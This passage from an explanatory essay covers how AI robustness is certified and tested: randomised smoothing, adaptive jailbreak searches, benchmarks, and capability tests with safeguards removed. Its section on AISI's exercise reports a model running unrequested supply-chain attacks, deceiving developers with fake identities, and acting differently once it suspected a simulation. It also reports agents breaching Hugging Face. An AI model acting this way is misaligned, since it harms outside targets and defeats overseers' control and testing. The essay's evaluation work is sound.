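Cohen and colleagues got around this by proving something about a modified classifier instead of the network. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a photograph and adds Gaussian noise to each. The noise shifts every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

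Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy. When there are two classes, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every alteration smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this point is 2.326, so R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which mathematicians call the ℓ2 norm. No alteration smaller than 1.16 can change the label, even if an expert with full knowledge of the network designs it.

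The proof is based on the worst network that fits the evidence. An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The winning label loses the most copies when the boundary between the two labels is flat and lies straight across the cloud's path. Then the label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. A share of 99% falls to 91% at d = 0.5 and to 50%, a tie, at d = 1.16. Any other network with the same p keeps at least this share, so its label is safe at any distance below 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the network.

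Levy and Perl's RoMA also uses randomly altered copies, but only to estimate how often the network misclassifies them. Smoothing uses them to rule out every harmful alteration within the radius, without assuming that the network's confidences follow a bell curve.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and used the results to calculate a cautious lower limit for p. If this limit was not above 50%, they did not certify the photograph. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is only about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

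The table shows some of their results on ImageNet, where they certified a sample of 500 photographs.

| Radius | Classified correctly and certified to this radius | Classified correctly without alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii require more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise, so the classifier also loses accuracy on unaltered photographs. The percentages are themselves typical-case results, since they come from a sample of ordinary photographs, and the 49% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The procedure took 110 seconds per image, and the laboratory has to repeat it for each new photograph. The developer must also deploy the smoothed classifier, because the proof does not apply to the network on its own.

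### What a certified radius leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, which is the whole scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by less than one step.

The radius also measures a distance between lists of numbers, which often differs from how similar people judge the inputs to be. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels is barely visible but changes most of its pixel values. The mismatch is worse with text. "Is 50 mg safe?" and "Is 500 mg safe?" differ by one character and may need opposite answers, while two customers can ask the same question with hardly a word in common. A certificate that small spelling changes leave the answer unchanged would cover the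 two dosage questions, whose answers ought to differ, but not the customers' rewording.

Proofs are also harder to apply to chat assistants than to classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so it is clear what it means for the output to stay the same. An assistant can phrase a safe or dangerous answer in many ways, so a proof would need a mathematical definition of "dangerous". A proof about variations on known questions also would not extend to new tasks. If the pharmacy's customers start asking the assistant to compare two prescriptions, and the certified set included no such requests, the proof does not cover the answers.

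Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on small numerical changes are a poor match for real threats. They defend the research because a system that fails under small changes will almost certainly also fail under realistic attacks. Testing a system with small changes is therefore more useful for refusing a certificate than for granting one.

Progress since 2019 has mostly been limited to images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still describes smoothing as the leading method for certifying images against changes in the ℓ2 norm, with the main practical limitation that a model must be trained from scratch to cope with noise. The international standards on the robustness of neural networks, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, include formal proofs among their methods, but Tamponi and colleagues note that such proofs rely on restrictive assumptions. As of November 2025, Europe had not adopted the part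 of the series on formal methods, and the existing and planned standards largely left out generative and general-purpose models. For the large chat models of 2026, there seems to be no proof that covers every message in a realistic set. Levy and Perl's 2026 procedure relies on random sampling for language models too, and the results below all come from searches.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

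Carlini and colleagues argue that every search should start from a threat model, because without one the claim that a system is secure is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Testers must also stay within the threat model. If a developer claims that a classifier withstands alterations of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, a tester who fools it with a larger alteration may have learned something useful about its practical value but has not refuted the claim.

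They recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which is Kerckhoffs' principle, followed by cryptographers since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, as long as it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. The design of the pharmacy's output filter is not such a secret, because former employees will know it and replacing it would take months.

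Testers should then use this knowledge to build an adaptive attack, designed to defeat the particular defence they are testing. Existing attacks are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. For example, many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of which small changes would raise the loss fastest. Some defences scramble the gradient, so these attacks fail even though the images that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can recover the gradient by querying the classifier. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

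The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Jailbreaks are prompts crafted to bypass a model's safeguards, while in prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, a speaker who had attacked safeguards for two years said that some had improved but all were still vulnerable. Each time defenders made progress, attackers had also developed better systems.

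In July 2026, FAR.AI published its own comparison of four leading models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. They found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the first one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

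The result for Grok and Gemini is a lower bound that no later test can undo. The search found no successful attack on Claude or GPT. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 random attacks without a success imply that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks built the same way would work. FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking either Claude or GPT above $14,200, but that figure applies only to its own search. Someone with an unpublished technique, or an attack built for one model's defences, might pay much less. FAR.AI describes the standard it published with the ranking as a floor and warns that meeting it does not make a model secure.

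The searchers' skill also mattered. Random assembly found only 63 of Grok's 448 jailbreaks and 18 of Gemini's 249, and expert-guided attacks found the rest with half as many attempts. A laboratory using only random assembly would have thought both models much harder to break.

Third-party evaluators can expect little official help with such searches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for these evaluators, but the document explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards from its scope.

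### One try or a hundred

Ten independent attempts raised an attacker's chance against system B from 20% to about 89%. By the same formula, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the success rate per attempt would have to be no higher than about 0.05%. By the 3/n rule, the laboratory would need almost 6,000 attempts without a success to show a rate that low.

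Safeguards can also reduce the number of attempts. If the pharmacy suspends an account after five suspicious messages, the same 1% rate gives the attacker only a 4.9% chance. This figure assumes the attacker has a single account, so the threat model should state how many accounts the attacker can open.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If one of 100 wordings of a forbidden request always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times still has a 1% chance, but one who tries each wording once is certain to succeed. If every wording instead worked 1% of the time, both attackers would have a 63% chance. When a laboratory reports only the 1% average, readers can't tell which case applies. An adaptive attacker may also do better than the formula predicts, because each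 refusal can help them choose what to try next.

Success rates also change when the attacker can hold a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models both with single messages and over several turns for its report *Proprietary Problems*. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations on GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell by 34.74 percentage points on Nova Lite. The worst-case rate could not have fallen, because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message. Cisco's figures are therefore success rates for the attacks its testers ran, not the highest rates any attacker could achieve.

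Cisco also found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations by 44.83 percentage points. A certificate that didn't state this setting could be badly wrong for a customer who had reasoning switched off.

### AILuminate: the same systems with and without attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests systems under both worst-case and typical-case conditions. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, measures responses to plainly worded harmful requests. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that it has over 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories. A group of AI models checks whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules, and the system gets one of five grades.

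Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, a violation rate of at most 0.1%. The other grades compare a system's violation rate with that of a reference system. Very Good means at most half the reference rate, Good means less than one and a half times, Fair means less than three times, and Poor covers the rest. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, Good covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so a system could violate the rules in one response out of five and still be Good. These grades help buyers compare products, but a certifier who wants to require a minimum level of performance has to set it separately.

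The jailbreak benchmark adds the attacks. Testers first give each system the harmful prompts in plain form, then give it versions rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The same evaluator judges both sets of responses. MLCommons calls the drop in the share of acceptable responses the Resilience Gap. Unlike an attack success rate alone, this comparison separates the effect of the attack from the system's ordinary tendency to comply.

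Version 0.5 covered 39 text systems. Their average share of acceptable responses fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Twenty-nine systems dropped by one grade and six by two. Three systems were graded Very Good on the plain prompts, but none did better than Good under attack.

The latest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), covers eight systems with openly available weights. It uses 264 plain prompts, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, and reports results for eleven attacks. The average violation rate rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress since version 0.5, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluator have all changed. The three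 smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, even violated the rules less often under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may have recognised and refused the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the evaluator could not read. As with Nova Lite, a negative gap means that the rate under attack is not a true worst case, since an attacker can always ask plainly. The 18.65% is an average over a fixed list of single-message attacks, none of which adapts to the system's replies. Average violation rates ranged from 12.0% to 35.7% across attack categories, so an attacker who used only the most effective category would succeed almost twice as often as the overall average.

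The benchmark is most informative about hazards that systems usually refuse to help with. For violent crimes, the violation rate rose from 1.56% on plain prompts (3 of 192 responses) to 16.67% under attack. For indiscriminate weapons, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. A laboratory that had tested only plain prompts would have ranked both among the safest categories. The plain prompts are not a sample of ordinary use, because MLCommons chose ones that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve systems in a preliminary test, while preferring those that most of the systems had handled safely.

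The evaluator is the benchmark's main weakness. In a check against human judgements, it passed 16.4% of the responses that violated the rules and flagged 37.9% of those that did not. With that many false alarms, a perfectly safe system would get a violation rate of 37.9%, about twice the average that the benchmark measured under attack. The evaluator must therefore raise far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the check, perhaps because more of the responses are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the violation rates as precise and argue that comparing systems with a common reference cancels part of the error. They add that some error would remain in the Resilience Gap if it varies between systems or between attacked and plain prompts, as it may.

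## Maximum-capability testing: models with their safeguards removed

An attack on a system with working safeguards can fail because the safeguards blocked it or because the model lacked the dangerous capability. In a maximum-capability test, the testers first remove the safeguards, so that only the model's ability limits the result. Developers and government institutes use these tests for the most severe kinds of misuse, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

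### How testers bring out the most a model can do

Testers start with a version of the model that does not refuse. Developers usually make one through extra training and call it a "helpful-only" model. Testers also switch off the filters, because a blocked answer would look like a failure even if it was correct.

The rest of elicitation involves giving the model every advantage an attacker might. Testers rewrite their prompts until the answers stop improving. They add tools, such as a web browser, and a scaffold, which is software that runs the tools, tracks progress and feeds the results back to the model. They also allow more computation, so the model can reason for longer or make many attempts, and they count the best one. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers set during training), testers should also train the model further, since anyone who downloads it can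 do the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, calls for testing with the highest system settings, a negligible refusal rate and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI chooses these conditions to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the system. A maximum-capability test is therefore a worst-case search over ways of using the model as well as over the messages sent to it.

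### What follows from failure and from success

If the strengthened model cannot do the harmful task, the released one very probably cannot either, because it has the same knowledge and less help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists such "inability arguments" among the usual ways to argue that a system's risk is acceptable. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not attempt it. Inability arguments have the advantage of not depending on a filter working or on users being honest about their purposes.

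The inference is only probable. Training a model to stop refusing can damage its other abilities, so testers should check that it still does as well on harmless tasks as it did before. A model may also hide what it can do. By the 3/n rule, 300 attempts without a success show only that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time with the testers' own prompts and tools.

If the strengthened model can do the task, the certifier learns that safety depends on the safeguards. The test does not measure how likely harm is, because that also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get access, and whether they can carry out the rest of the plan. OpenAI therefore requires a separate report on safeguards, which lists the ways harm could occur, the measures against each, and the evidence that those measures work.

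Astra went through both stages. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI scaled up its safeguard tests in response. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whose request was among the other 8.5% would still have to get past OpenAI's monitoring.

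### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Monitoring offers no protection when a developer publishes the weights, because users can run the model on their own computers. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that developers of other open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers instead wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss.

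The researchers assumed that an attacker would be a group with technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such a group could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and then trained versions of it for biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from dangerous there. They described their methods only in outline and did not release the strengthened models.

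The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the threshold under "Critical", in both fields. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Removing the refusals made a large difference in biology. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The strengthened version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. However, it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek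 R1 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The model had never refused these tests, and its improvement on professional-level hacking exercises was within statistical noise. It scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. They estimate that the model would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional exercises. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

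These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The strengthened gpt-oss was on average less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the threshold, and it added little to what attackers could get from existing open models. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss adds, because the researchers strengthened gpt-oss but not its rivals, so it errs on the side of caution. But the researchers also warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which looks alarming compared with the one before.

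### A lower bound on ability

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse. As in a search for attacks, success proves that the model has the capability, but failure gives the certifier no upper limit on what attackers could achieve with methods the testers did not try. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for this, arguing that the whole point of such evaluations is to put an upper bound on capabilities.

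Testers can get some idea of the gap between their results and an attacker's by trying different methods and checking whether the score keeps rising. On the hacking exercises, Wallace and colleagues tried three approaches besides their main training method, and none added more than four percentage points. This suggests the model was near its limit for the methods they tried. They list other methods that might have done better, including larger sets of training tasks, scaffolds that divide the work among several agents, and further training on the biological documents that OpenAI had removed from the original data.

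A certifier can also require a margin. If a score of 60% would be alarming, the certifier might refuse to pass any model that scores above 30%. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because it has to cover techniques not yet invented. The certifier could also treat a capability as present until someone has ruled it out, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra. This is safer, but it makes developers pay for safeguards that may be unnecessary.

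In either case, the test result becomes less reliable as elicitation techniques improve. OpenAI says that it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, and Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model has not changed. A developer who still controls access to the model can add those safeguards. A developer who has released the weights would discover the problem too late to withdraw the model, so an open-weight model should have to pass by a larger margin before release.

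Readers can judge the size of the gap only if they know which methods the testers tried. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, checked what eight developers had disclosed about models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 against the EU Code of Practice's rule on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. The institute found no methods mentioned by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have used good elicitation without reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

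### One model, one day, two scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a harmless benchmark, show how large the gap can be. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Models are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported results for the same model under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it sees and remembers.

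| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra did better with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. The 99.9% result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with a little. Testers who tried only one setting, or assumed that the most expensive one would be the best, could have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

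OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the same two features turned on. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. If playing these games were a dangerous skill and a certifier passed any model scoring below 20%, Sol would have passed with the official harness. An attacker could then have raised its score above that limit by changing two settings that OpenAI offers to every developer who uses its models.

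ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A maximum-capability test needs the Provider Adapter result. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that comparing a score from one with a score from the other is meaningless. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

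### Hacking a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a maximum-capability result for cyberattacks on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy in which AISI had planted no way in for an attacker. The models had their safeguards disabled and had to take control of the network's research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

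GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The task was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, one Windows security feature was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. But the models also had no internet access, and AISI thought that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

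The result shows what the two Astra models can do in a simulation. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI's result is not evidence for or against that claim about the safeguards.

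### Astra's attacks outside the permitted targets

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI had also tested it with its filters off to see whether it would attack anything outside a limited set of permitted targets in an entirely simulated security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

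Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the 29.2% measures propensity as well as capability. It shows that Astra can carry out such an attack in the simulation and sometimes chooses to. GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show that it lacked the ability, since it may not have tried.

The figure is a poor estimate of how often the released system would attack outsiders. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that should block this activity, and did not measure how many attacks they would have stopped. The exercise also created an opportunity that few ordinary tasks offer. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI clarified in the instructions which targets were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt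 the same attacks outside a simulation. The main limitation AISI names is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. One evaluation tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. Both sets of results may be correct, since Astra could behave better on everyday coding work and in the situations OpenAI tested, but worse in the one AISI constructed. A certifier who reported either ranking without its scenario would be in the same position as the laboratories that disagreed about the two pharmacy assistants.

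Removing safeguards also makes the test dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation for which the company had turned off its production safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Testers can reduce the danger by cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but then they elicit less capability than a real attacker could. In another exercise, AISI left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it. A certificate should therefore state what the laboratory withheld from the model for safety.

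### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Experts testing a strengthened model are in a very different position from an ordinary person using a chat assistant. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary case in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of the novices with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without access. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with the models and five without.

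The trial measured the average result among novices doing physical work, whereas the gpt-oss study measured the best written answers that specialists could get from a modified model. The trial's result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that a strengthened gpt-oss, also from mid-2025, beat experts on written questions about biological threats. Knowing the steps of a procedure does not give a novice the manual skill to carry it out, and a novice may not know what to ask or which answer to distrust. Gpt-oss was also weak at finding errors in protocols, which would matter more to novices because their experiments will often go wrong.

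The trial's results are also consistent with a real effect. With so few successes, the models could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter, more than doubled them, or done anything in between. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Small improvements are particularly hard to detect when a procedure has many steps. In a hypothetical case where success requires five independent steps and a model raises the chance of completing each from 55% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from 5.0% to 7.8%, or from about four people to six in a group of 77.

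The British government's assessment is more worrying. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of tests by AISI and finds that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done. AI can help people with particular tasks without producing a visible improvement in a trial where hardly anyone succeeds.

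A certifier could use a trial like this to support a claim about novices and the models they used, but not about later models. In AISI's simulated network, attempts consistently failed with GPT-5.6 Sol and consistently succeeded with GPT-6 Astra. The certifier also couldn't assume that novices will always have to do their own elicitation. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so one skilled group can strengthen a model and let everyone else download it.

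## The argument for worst-case conditions: attackers, scale and irreversible harm

In the biology trial, novices got little visible help from AI models, yet specialists found that a strengthened gpt-oss could beat experts on written questions. A certifier who has both kinds of result needs a reason to let the more worrying one decide the verdict. The usual argument has four premises:

- Attackers choose the conditions under which they attack.
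- A system with enough users will show even its rarest failures.
- Some harms are so large or so permanent that an average hides them.
- A general-purpose model has no single intended use from which to draw a sample.

### How common attacks have to be

System A, the first of the two pharmacy assistants, fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 60% of attacks. System B fails on 0.5% and 20%. If a share q of all requests are attacks, the expected failure rates are

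A: 0.001(1 − q) + 0.6q

B: 0.005(1 − q) + 0.2q

As before, the two systems fail equally often when about 1% of requests are attacks. If q is the share of requests that are attacks, and a successful attack does H times the harm of an ordinary failure, the two systems do equal harm when 0.4Hq = 0.004(1 − q). For large H, the break-even share is about 1/(100H). With H = 1,000, B does less harm when more than about 1 request in 100,000 is an attack.

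*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a calculation of this kind for three image classifiers. One has no defence against attacks, and another has a defence that lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The defended classifier is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The third is more accurate than the defended classifier on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one, but however often attackers are present, one of the other two does better. Similarly, either A or B would always do better than a system C that failed on 0.4% of ordinary requests and 50% of attacks.

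This calculation shows that rare attacks can outweigh everything else, but it is still an average. A critic of worst-case testing can accept it and tell the certifier to estimate q and H, then choose the system with the lower expected harm. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote part of the paper with Gilmer, takes roughly this view. He thinks that assuming an attacker is never present is too optimistic in most cases, and that assuming one is always present is too pessimistic.

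### Attackers respond to the certificate

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that q, the share of requests that are attacks, depends on which system the pharmacy chooses. If 0.5% of requests are attacks today, A fails on 0.4% of all requests and B on 0.6%, so the certifier prefers A. But if word spreads that most attacks on A succeed, more attackers will come. Once attacks exceed 0.83% of requests, A fails more often than B would have at 0.5%.

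The US Department of Homeland Security made this mistake in 2006, according to a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. The department had ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them, based on its experts' probabilities for each choice the terrorists might make. The committee objected that this treats terrorists like floods or earthquakes. Terrorists watch the country's defences and adjust their plans, so the probability of a given choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee added that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack. It recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

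Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first. Any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train against. If the defender goes first, the model has to withstand whatever the attacker invents afterwards. Certification puts the defender in this weaker position, because the certificate covers one fixed version that attackers can study for as long as it is on sale.

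### Minimising the maximum loss

Game theory describes what a defender should do in this position. In the following invented example, the pharmacy can afford one of two filters, and attackers have two methods.

| | Success rate of method 1 | Success rate of method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter X | 10% | 50% |
| Filter Y | 30% | 25% |

If 90% of last year's attacks used method 1, filter X would have let through 14% of them and filter Y 29.5%. A laboratory that sampled last year's attacks would recommend X. But attackers who can see that the pharmacy has installed X will switch to method 2 and succeed half the time. Against Y, they can succeed at most 30% of the time. Y is therefore the *minimax* choice, the one that minimises the maximum loss.

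The pharmacy could do slightly better by choosing a filter at random for each message, with a one-in-nine chance of picking X. Each attack method would then succeed 27.8% of the time, and attackers could keep the pharmacy from lowering that rate further by mixing their methods in the right proportion. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a balance point exists in every game with two players, finitely many options and exactly opposed interests.

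Minimax is a reasonable rule here because, if attackers will see the filter and use the best method against it, the expected loss under each filter is the maximum loss. This justifies taking a maximum over methods of attack, but not assuming that every request is an attack, since the pharmacy's ordinary customers will still send requests whatever attackers do. The number of ordinary customers therefore still matters when the certifier weighs losses from attacks against losses from ordinary mistakes.

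### Few, weak or easily deterred attackers

The game gives a misleading answer when attackers cannot or will not play their best move. A simple model makes the choice to attack an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council recommended. If each attempt costs an attacker $10, a successful attack takes on average 1.7 attempts against A and five against B, so it costs about $17 or $50. The result depends on what success is worth to the attacker:

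- If it is worth $100, attackers go after both systems, and B's greater resistance prevents many successful attacks.
- If it is worth $30, they attack A and leave B alone, so the case for B is even stronger than the success rates suggest.
- If it is worth $10, they attack neither. The only remaining difference is the rate of ordinary failures, and A is better.

Gilmer and colleagues give real examples of weak incentives to attack. Companies use malware detectors that they know a determined attacker could fool, in settings where attackers have little to gain from trying. Attackers may also have an easier route. Researchers have designed subtle alterations to stop signs that make a driverless car misread them, but this takes skill and does not always work, and it is easier to knock the sign over. Likewise, someone who can find a poison recipe in a library has little reason to attack a pharmacy's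 AI assistant, and a successful attack would add little to the harm they could already do.

Planners who consider only the worst attack can neglect what is known about actual adversaries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) makes this criticism of bioterrorism assessments, which it says have traditionally concentrated on unlikely worst-case scenarios.

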